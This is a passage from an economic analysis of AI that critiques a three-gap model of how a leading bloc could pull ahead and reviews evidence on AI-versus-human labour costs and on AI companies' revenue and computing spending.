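- The technology gap, x, measures how much more the leader gets from each unit of labour, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
- The deployment gap, z, measures how much more labour the leader has per person once AI workers count alongside people.
- The hardware gap, h, measures how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

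Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.5 means the leader has 1.65 times as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Because the gaps are logarithms, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, y = x + z. If both are 0.25, the income gap is 0.5 and the leader's income is 1.65 times the follower's.

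This sum assumes that the leader immediately builds the ordinary factories and machines that its better technology can use. In the model's slow version, the income gap starts at 70% of the sum and rises as the leader builds this capital.

At first the leader has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen all three gaps. Once these advantages have faded, three equations determine what happens:

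Yearly change in x = λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

Yearly change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)

Yearly change in h = λh × h + μ × y

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. They are usually negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology, adopts AI and builds data centres. When λ is −0.15, a gap halves in about 4.6 years.

The other terms describe how one gap affects another. β is the effect of deployment on technology, since developers learn how to improve AI by running it at scale. If β is 0.2, a leader with a 10% advantage in deployment gains about 2% a year in technology. ρ is the effect of better technology on deployment, and μ is the effect of higher income on hardware.

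The term with τ represents a bottleneck that applies only when z is greater than h. A leader with twice the follower's hardware may want to use three times as much AI labour, but it can run only twice as much. The labour it can't run brings no learning or income, and the bottleneck pulls the deployment gap back towards the hardware gap. So "scarce hardware" in this model means that the leader's planned deployment advantage exceeds its hardware advantage. A worldwide chip shortage could fail to meet that definition.

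### Three ways for the gap to widen

If better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, λx becomes positive, and the technology gap grows without any other feedback. At the highest λx in the simulation, 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. Because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, each doubling squares that ratio. A leader that was twice as good as the follower becomes 4 times as good, then 16 times, then 256 times.

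Without self-improvement, the gap can still widen through learning from use, as long as hardware is ample. More deployment improves the technology, and better technology increases deployment. The gap widens if this loop is stronger than the follower's ability to catch up:

β × ρ > λx × λz

When hardware is scarce, deployment can grow only as fast as hardware does, and reinvestment takes over. Higher income buys more hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. The condition becomes:

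β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

A shortage of chips slows the leader but also protects its lead, because the richer side can afford to expand its capacity faster. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. Slow investment in ordinary factories matters less. With ample hardware, it delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop it.

### A worked example

One of Sytsma's illustrations is a "stable gap", in which the leader stays ahead for 20 years without running away. All three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

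With ample hardware, the gap widens because β × ρ is 0.08, which exceeds the catch-up term of −0.15 × −0.15, or 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the gap closes because β × μ is only 0.010, which is less than the catch-up term of −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05), or 0.015. If μ rises to 0.1, β × μ rises to 0.020 and the catch-up term falls to 0.0075, so the gap widens again.

The table shows how much these differences matter when investment is fast and the initial gaps are 0.25 in both technology and the AI labour that the hardware can run.

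| Hardware | Reinvestment (μ) | What the gap does in the long run | Income ratio at the start | Income ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 0.05 | Doubles every 5 years | 1.65 | About 1,500 |
| Scarce | 0.05 | Halves every 32 years | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| Scarce | 0.1 | Doubles every 14 years | 1.65 | 3.9 |

The conditions in the first row couldn't last, because the hardware gap would eventually settle at only about 30% of the deployment gap. Hardware would then become scarce, and the second row would apply. In that row, the leader loses ground so slowly that a follower would notice little change in 20 years. In the third row, the gap widens, but it would take about 44 years to reach 100-fold.

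The tipping point between the last two rows is a μ of about 0.064. Sytsma's range for μ is 0.003 to 0.1, which he equates with spending 0.3% to 10% of national output on AI infrastructure each year. The low end is close to the world's spending on cloud computing in late 2025, and the high end represents mobilisation on the scale of a war. On that reading, the leader in the example would have to spend more than 6% of its output on AI infrastructure each year for its lead to grow.

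### What the 4,000 runs found

For each run, Sytsma picked each value at random from a range, with every value in the range equally likely. He based the range for deployment on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of people, and the range for hardware on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He had no evidence for β and ρ and let them vary from 0 to 1.

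He then counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that ratio, a leader that spends 10% of its output on AI hardware spends ten times the follower's entire output.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Reaches 100-fold, fast investment | Reaches 100-fold, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
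| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The length of the head start doesn't affect whether the gap closes, which happens in about a fifth of the runs. A longer head start only makes a widening gap more likely to reach 100-fold in time.

Of the 4,000 runs, 2,024 reached 100-fold. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of these, reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and learning from use drove the other 2. According to Sytsma's summary, the median run with self-improving AI took about 10 years to reach 100-fold, and the fastest took about 3. Without self-improvement, the median was 14.5 years.

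In the remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold. On average, the leader's income in these runs was only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages because the feedback favours the leader. But his definition also requires that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically, and a 30% lead after two decades is weak evidence of that.

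### How one assumption shapes the result

The result that about half of all runs reach 100-fold depends heavily on the range for λx. This value is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of runs, which means those runs have self-improving AI from the start. The gap can't close in any of them, because the other λ values are never positive, and with those ranges a positive λx always breaks the conditions for the gap to close.

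About 2,500 runs should therefore have self-improving AI and about 1,500 should not. Roughly 78% of the runs with self-improving AI reached 100-fold, compared with about 5% of the runs without it. The gap closed in more than half of the runs without self-improving AI.

The overall figure averages two very different results, weighted by the assumed probability of self-improving AI. If that probability were one in five and the rest of the model stayed the same, about 20% of runs would reach 100-fold, compared with about 5% if self-improvement were ruled out.

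The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) guessed that automating AI research could make software progress several times faster. Sytsma took a fourfold increase, assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and assumed that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. This gives 0.53, which he rounded down. If he had halved both fractions, the limit would have been about 0.13, and only about 30% of the runs would have had self-improving AI.

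This calculation also doesn't match the equation. The calculation gives how much the gap grows each year, but the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 100 times as good, the equation multiplies that ratio by about 20 in the following year, and the calculation by about 1.7. The model may therefore exaggerate how fast a large lead grows and understate how fast a small one does.

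The head start itself can also account for much of the final wealth gap. In each year of the head start, outside advantages can widen the technology gap and the deployment gap by as much as 1 each. Two years at that maximum bring both gaps to 2, which makes the leader about 55 times as rich as the follower before any feedback or catching up. Few runs start out so unequal, but the longest head starts produce the most 100-fold wealth gaps partly because those runs begin closer to 100-fold.

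When Sytsma replaced the 100-fold mark with a 50-fold one, the share of runs that reached it changed by about one percentage point. Changing capital's share of income from 30% to 10% changed the share of runs that ended in a decisive advantage by less than a point. These checks support the pattern within the chosen ranges, but they don't show whether 62% is a reasonable figure for the chance of self-improvement.

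Two economies that start out equal would reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years only if one grew about 26 percentage points a year faster throughout. Sytsma's earlier model, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), gives some idea of how demanding that is. It compared an economy that develops autonomous AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool. Growth advantages of 25 percentage points or more appeared by 2045 when agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. The advantages were much smaller when research was only partly automated.

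With β and ρ spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 86% of the runs without self-improvement meet the condition for learning from use. Only two runs reached 100-fold that way, because deployment usually outran hardware, after which the gap depended on reinvestment. This shows that learning rarely acts alone in the simulation, not that its effect is weak. The effect may still be weak in reality, since Korinek and Vipra's doubts about the value of user data suggest that high values of β may be unrealistic.

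### What the follower could do

Sytsma went back to the runs that reached 100-fold and let the follower respond when the leader's income first passed five times its own. He tried two policies. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new capacity. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

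The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

| Policy | Self-improving AI? | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment | Yes | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several parts of that loop at once. When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by about seven years without self-improving AI, but by little more than a year with it. The follower can still be far behind when the gap stays below 100-fold. With self-improving AI and strong denial, only 8% of runs ended with a gap below 50-fold.

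These results depend on how strong Sytsma made the policies. The strong version of denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.25, the middle of the self-improving range, it falls to 0.19, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would work far better, but it isn't clear what that policy would be. The follower also needs a way to impose these limits. A poorer bloc could restrict the leader's access to chips only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's machines.

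Sytsma concludes that an early, weak response works better than a late, strong one, and that a policy may work when the income gap is twofold but fail when it is fivefold or tenfold. With self-improving AI, strong denial kept the gap below 100-fold in about a quarter of runs if the follower acted early, and in fewer runs the longer it waited.

But in the equations, no gap is too large to reverse. Every term is proportional to a gap, so if all the gaps double, they change twice as fast in the same direction. A policy strong enough to make a small gap shrink permanently would do the same to a large one. Late action fails in the simulation because the gap is already close to 100-fold and keeps growing if the policy is too weak to reverse it. In reality, a large gap could leave the follower too poor to pay for the policy or too weak to enforce it. The model leaves out effects like these, so it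 may understate the value of acting early.

### Copying, trade and time

The model holds the catch-up rate fixed, however far ahead the leader is. Sytsma acknowledges that copying may speed up when the gap is large, since the follower has more to gain. Suppose λx is 0.2 at first but falls by 0.05 for each unit of the technology gap. With no other feedback, the gap would stop growing at 4, when the leader is 55 times ahead. Sytsma accepts that under such a rule the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

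The model has only two blocs, and they don't trade, so it can't represent Forethought's example of German factories that buy American AI labour and keep much of the gain. A follower that could buy the leader's AI would have a smaller deployment gap even if its own technology were far behind. Trade might also help the leader, because a follower that can import AI products has less reason to develop its own. A third bloc might ally with the follower or become another customer for the leader.

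The model also tracks gaps but not how fast either economy grows, so it doesn't show how far behind the follower is in time. A 100-fold income gap is a lag of about 156 years if the leader has been growing at 3% a year, but only 13 months if the leader's income has been doubling every two months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead measures how far the follower lags in time. Its follower starts six months behind and advances through diffusion from the leader and through its own research, which speeds up as its AI improves. The simulation can therefore estimate when the follower will have the leader's present abilities. This matters to a government worried about a rival's weapons, because a rival that is 100 times poorer today could still have the same weapons next year.

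The model fits companies even less well than it fits blocs. A bloc's income includes what its customers gain from AI, and Sytsma assumes competitive markets with no monopoly profits. If competition eliminates American developers' profits, their American customers gain what the developers lose, so the bloc is no poorer, but the developers have nothing to reinvest. But a company can raise money from outside investors, so its spending on hardware depends less on its own income than a bloc's does.

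### No price for AI labour

The three equations leave out the cost of an AI worker and the cost of a person doing the same job. The simulation does vary AI's productivity, from 1 to 16 times that of a person. Sytsma justifies the top of the range by noting that an AI can work about four times as many hours a week and might be four times as efficient. But an AI that does the work of 16 people and costs as much as 20 is more expensive than hiring people, and the model would still count all of its output as a gain.

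The model includes lower running costs only indirectly, as one reason better technology leads to more deployment. It therefore assumes that AI labour already costs less than the break-even cost, or soon will.

One way to represent expensive AI labour would be to set ρ to zero, so that better technology no longer leads firms to use more of it. The left side of the condition for learning from use is then zero, which rules out that route. Reinvestment is also ruled out, because it requires the leader to want more AI than its hardware can run. Only self-improvement remains, and someone would have to fund the research without income from selling AI labour.

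### While people still do most of the work

The main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. In an appendix, Sytsma drops this assumption and writes total labour per person as:

(1 + n^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here n is the number of AI workers per person, and σ measures how easily AI can replace people. If σ is infinite, ε is 1 and total labour is 1 + n. The table shows how much more labour the leader has when it uses twice as many AI workers per person as the follower.

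| AI workers per person, follower and leader | Leader's extra labour, perfect substitutes | Leader's extra labour, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 9% | 21% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 46% |
| 10 and 20 | 91% | 73% |
| 100 and 200 | 99% | 89% |

In both columns, a twofold lead in AI workers adds little to the leader's labour while people still do most of the work, but nearly doubles it once AI does almost everything. Imperfect substitution increases the value of the lead in the first row and reduces it in the others, which fits Sytsma's statement that it can either weaken or strengthen the leader's advantage.

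The feedback also depends on how much of the work AI does. Sytsma expresses this as the percentage by which total labour rises when the number of AI workers rises by 1%:

s = n^ε / (1 + n^ε)

The strength of any loop that runs through deployment is roughly proportional to s. In the worked example with ample hardware, the learning loop had a strength of 0.08 and had to exceed 0.0225 to widen the gap, so s would have to exceed about 0.28. If σ is 2, that takes about 15 AI workers for every 100 people. With fewer, the follower catches up faster than the leader learns, even with the same technology and the same values of β and ρ.

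## What AI work costs compared with human work

The feedback in Sytsma's model is weak until AI does a substantial share of the work, and firms will give AI that share only where it costs less than people. Researchers began comparing these costs in 2025, mostly for office work and programming. Some found that AI cost a few per cent as much as a person, and others found that it cost several times as much. Much of the difference comes from what each researcher counted as a cost.

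### Why the price per token misleads

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University figures quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

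But an employer wants finished work, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they use to produce it. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and uses ten million on a task, while another costs $10 per million and uses one million. The task costs $20 with the first model and $10 with the second, despite the second's higher price per token.

Tokens also have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill of a coding agent, an AI system that works through a programming task by itself, at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. On the lowest effort setting, text that the model had already processed and could reread at a discount made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the bill. The text that the agent wrote was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill.

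A cheap attempt may also fail. On one of the paper's five tasks, the agent, given only the original bug report, fixed the bug 47% of the time on its lowest effort setting and 99% of the time on higher settings.

### The cost of a finished task

An employer has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and for someone to tell them apart. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed and the checker catches every failure, the average cost is:

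Cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $20 and checking it costs $50. If the AI succeeds half the time, the employer needs two attempts on average and pays $140 per finished task. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the average cost is $87.50. A person who charges $100 for the task is therefore cheaper than the AI at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

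The AI breaks even when its success rate equals the combined cost of an attempt and a check, divided by the cost of hiring the person. In this example, that rate is 70%. Even if the AI were free to run, it would have to succeed half the time to break even, because checking alone costs half as much as hiring the person.

An AI that has failed a task once may fail again for the same reason, so an employer might give the task to a person after the first failure. At a success rate of 50%, the average cost is $120, which is $70 for the AI's attempt plus half of the $100 for the person. The AI still breaks even at a success rate of 70%.

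Careless checking can make AI look cheaper than it is. If the checker misses one failure in five, the employer accepts 60% of the attempts instead of 50%, and the cost per accepted task falls from $140 to $117. But one in six of the accepted results is faulty. If each faulty result costs $1,000 to fix, that adds an average of $167 to the cost per accepted task.

### How reliability falls with the length of a task

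METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before an AI becomes unreliable. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In November 2025, METR initially estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. By April 2026, the longest 50% horizon had reached about 17 hours, according to Globaia, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

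*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a rule from Ord to describe how AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. If an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate has a half-life. An AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The rule gave Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, which overstated its reliability on short tasks.

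The rule still helps show how costs grow. The table is based on a half-life of four hours and an engineer who costs $120 an hour. An attempt costs $5 and checking it costs $30 for each hour of the engineer's work that the attempt replaces.

| Length of task | AI's success rate | AI's cost per finished task | Engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | $42 | $120 |
| 4 hours | 50% | $280 | $480 |
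| 8 hours | 25% | $1,120 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 6% | $8,960 | $1,920 |

The AI is cheaper than a human for tasks of up to about seven hours. If it cost nothing to run, that limit would rise only to eight hours, because most of the cost comes from checking its work. If its half-life doubled, the limit would double to 14 hours. *Agent economics* likewise concludes that the half-life is the only quantity that matters much.

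An employer can sometimes avoid the limit by splitting a long task. If 16 hours of work divides into four parts that someone can check separately, the AI does the whole job for $1,120. This works for a program made of independent components, but not for research if nobody can judge the approach until the end.

### Tests of AI against people

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart from METR to calculate what several AI agents cost per hour of human work they could do. The chart plotted the length of task each agent could complete half of the time against the amount it spent on computing. A human software engineer on the same chart cost $120 an hour.

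Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour on the tasks where they were most economical, but costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of an agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

These costs are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail, so a successful 45-minute task cost about $20 with GPT-5, compared with $90 for the engineer. A successful two-hour task cost $480, twice as much as the engineer, not counting the cost of checking the work. Ord warns that METR had only estimated prices for the OpenAI models and that the true costs might be several times lower. If GPT-5 cost a third as much, it would have been cheaper than the engineer on two-hour tasks too.

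Two months earlier, OpenAI had tested a much wider range of work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), using tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. The best models came close to matching the experts' work. In its announcement, OpenAI said that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts. That comparison counted only the time and price of running the models and, as OpenAI pointed out, left out human oversight.

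In a newer study, *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) put dollar figures on the same kind of comparison. They ran five models on the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI had made public, and valued each task at the time the expert had taken multiplied by the median wage in that occupation. Another AI model then compared the AI's work with the expert's without being told which was which. They credited the AI's work with the full value of the task if it was judged at least as good as the expert's, and with nothing otherwise.

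The best of the five, the Chinese open model GLM 5.2, produced work worth an average of $74.19 per task and cost $1.92 to run. Hardware use accounted for almost all of the $1.92. The electricity, about 0.12 kilowatt-hours, would cost roughly one cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. So a chip shortage could make this work much more expensive, but cheaper power would barely reduce its cost.

The study doesn't include the cost of checking the AI's work. An employer could spend up to $72 per task on checking before the AI lost its cost advantage, enough for nearly an hour and a half of review at $50 an hour. The judge also makes mistakes. Zeinali and colleagues compared its verdicts on 32 results with those of human experts, and the verdicts matched on 23.

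More importantly, people can use AI too. Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had AI assistance. These experts took 23% less time than unassisted experts, and GLM 5.2 matched the quality of their work about half as often. Its value after running costs fell by 70%, to about $22 per task. Spending $50 to check the output would turn that into a loss of $28. So as AI improves, the people a developer competes with also become more productive, as long as human skill still adds something.

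AI did far worse on long projects in 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product designs, animations and games. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The freelancers had charged about $630 per project on average, so at that success rate AI would have saved money only if each attempt, including checking the result, cost less than $16. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the calculation shows that a low success rate can cancel out the savings from cheap attempts.

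All these tests provide clear instructions and the necessary files. Epoch AI judged in February 2026 that such tests cover a wide range of digital work, but that their tasks are too self-contained to show that the work can be fully automated. An accountant, for example, also has to notice when a client has left something out and find out what is missing. Even if an AI can do half of an accountant's tasks for $2 each, it can't be counted as half a worker if the employer still needs the accountant for the rest.

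### Falling prices and rising costs at the frontier

Researchers disagree about how fast AI is getting cheaper. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of about 50. Its newer estimate, from Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is a factor of 13 a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

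The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctorate-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller fall in the cost of achieving a given score, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also found that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. The table uses invented costs per task to show how both can be true. The cost of each task falls by a factor of ten every year, but the newest task AI can do costs three times as much as the newest task did the year before.

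| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Harder task | No AI can do it | $30 | $3 |
| Hardest task | No AI can do it | No AI can do it | $90 |

AI gets much cheaper for employers who keep using it for simple tasks, but for those who always buy the newest ability, the cost of a task rises from $10 to $90.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the average list price of a token at a given level of quality. This price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the decline occurred in 2025, and it came entirely from the release of better models at similar prices. The average across all models falls more slowly than the price of the cheapest adequate model because many expensive models stay on the market.

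Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. His data don't show whether the quality-adjusted price has risen or fallen. He had to assume that each model had always used as many tokens per task as it did in the summer of 2026, and his data included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. His results can't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, and they don't confirm it.

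Part of any fall in price may come from competition between developers rather than better technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open models, where competition matters less to the trend, and subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. They estimated that better algorithms brought about a threefold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times for the same estimate. The distinction matters to a leading developer because a price cut forced by rivals reduces its income, whereas a better algorithm reduces its costs.

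### If the first AGI is expensive

The first AGI would probably have the high running costs of a frontier model, which supports Ord's concern that it could cost more than people who can do the same work. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

Suppose the first AGI costs $500,000 a year per AI worker, and each person it would replace costs $100,000 a year. The table shows how soon an AI worker would cost the same as a person if its cost fell at each of the rates above.

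| Rate at which the cost falls | Time to break even |
|---|---|
| 75 times a year (Roodman and Bye, new abilities) | 4.5 months |
| 13 times a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | 7.5 months |
| 3 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only) | 18 months |
| 40% a year (Zhu, average price of a token) | 3 years 2 months |

If a follower is six months behind and benefits from the same savings, the leader has the market for ordinary labour to itself for only six weeks at the fastest rate. At the other rates, the head start ends before AI labour becomes profitable.

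A leader could preserve its head start by keeping its cost-cutting methods secret, but secrecy might also slow further cost reductions. Today's falling prices result from the work of many developers, who publish some of their methods and train small models on the answers of large ones. A leader that withdrew from this exchange could still use what others published, but it would have to do the rest of the work to lower its AGI's cost alone.

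### AI bills and salaries

Some firms already spend as much on AI as on staff. Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* reports that the four-person company Swan AI spent more than $113,000 on AI in one month. Uber had used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April, largely because of coding tools, according to Jacobs in *At Nvidia, compute already costs more than employees*. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes individual users with bills above $150,000 a month.

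These examples are unusual. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, puts the median software company's AI spending at $137 a year per engineer. The top 1% spend $89,000, or 40% of the cost of a senior engineer. Anthropic told customers to expect to pay about $13 for each day a developer used its coding tool, or less than $3,000 over a working year. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that coding AI will cost more than developers' salaries by 2028.

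A large AI bill can still be less than the cost of hiring people to do the same work. Swan AI's bill of $113,000 a month would cover about 13 salaries of $100,000 a year, so if its AI does the work of 20 people, the company is saving money. For a software company in Tunguz's top 1%, AI pays for itself if it makes each engineer at least 40% more productive. Some of the heaviest users have a weaker reason to spend, since Landymore says many tech workers treat their token bills as a contest.

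Productivity is harder to measure than spending. In a randomised experiment that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI sped programmers up, but METR did not trust its estimate of how much, because many programmers had left out tasks that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

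Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams, found in 2025 that programmers on the teams that used AI most merged 98% more code changes but completed only 21% more tasks. The time their colleagues spent reviewing each change rose by 91%. Measuring output by the amount of code would therefore greatly overstate the gain from AI. If AI costs 40% of an engineer's salary and the engineer finishes 21% more work, the firm loses money. This wasn't an experiment, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, but the result fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that checking would become the bottleneck.

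### Where AI is already cheaper

AI's cost is already well below break-even for short digital tasks that someone can check quickly. Programmers can test a small change to a program automatically, and a reader can see within minutes whether a summary or a spreadsheet is usable. GLM 5.2 cost $2 per task, which leaves plenty of money for such checks. But GLM 5.2 is an open model, so a leader in AGI would earn little from work that this model can do.

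AI is still more expensive than human work for tasks that take as long to check as to do. A lawyer who must read every case an AI cites, to make sure it exists and supports the argument, saves little by having the AI find them. AI is also more expensive when a missed mistake is very costly. If one in a hundred of an AI's engineering drawings contains an error that causes $100,000 of damage, each drawing has an expected error cost of $1,000, which may be more than an engineer would charge.

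Nobody has reliable figures for digital work that lasts weeks. METR's measurements become uncertain for tasks of 16 hours, and an employee also works with colleagues, adapts to changing instructions and deals with problems that nobody has written down. Until AI can do this too, a developer can't calculate the cost of an AI worker from the cost of separate tasks.

Physical work is the largest gap in the evidence. Epoch AI assessed in February 2026 how well robots performed industrial, household and navigation tasks, but success rates only partly determine cost. Employers have not published comparable cost figures for general-purpose robots, so the numbers here are invented. A robot that costs $50,000, lasts for 10,000 hours of work and is half as fast as a person would cost $10 for each hour of human work it replaces. If a supervisor paid $30 an hour had to watch four such robots, that would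 add $15, before repairs, electricity and broken goods. The measured falls in the price of AI come from software and chips, so they are no reason to expect motors, gears and repairs to get cheaper at the same rate.

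## What the AI companies' revenue and spending show

Company accounts can show, at least for today's AI, whether a developer earns enough from AI labour to buy more computing power, which tests of single tasks can't. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published accounts until October 2026, when Anthropic released its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, so much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed sources.

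### Revenue since 2024

Both companies describe their growth in annualised revenue, or run rate. The table gives the main figures and where they come from.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | More than $20 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | About $50 billion | Company, to investors |
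| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | Earlier in 2026 | $47 billion, then $65 billion | Press, before the filing |
| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | $71 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing |

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the two press figures for Anthropic, and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives the company's own. Unnamed sources can be badly wrong. For example, in late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion, about 40% more than the company told its investors.

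A run rate can also be based on a single day's sales. OpenAI's advertising business reached a run rate of $3 billion a year on Cyber Monday, which assumes that every day of the year sells as well as that one. Friar said she didn't want to oversell the figure, Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

Quarterly revenue is more reliable. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to press reports collected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

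The two companies count revenue differently, however. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Partner fees and marketing together came to about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the same share from its third-quarter revenue would leave about $13.7 billion, still more than OpenAI's total.

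### Who pays for the computing power

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that $2.38 billion of that spending went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

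Anthropic's customers therefore paid for all of its computing power in those six months, including the two-thirds that didn't serve them. Salaries, partner fees and other costs turned the surplus into an operating loss of $693 million, but some of those costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

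The much larger net loss that Anthropic reported, $80.7 billion, is weak evidence about the loop. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from loans that investors can exchange for shares. These loans become more valuable when Anthropic does, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though the company has spent nothing.

Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its computing costs in the first nine months of the year rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the year before. That implies it spent about $9.8 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

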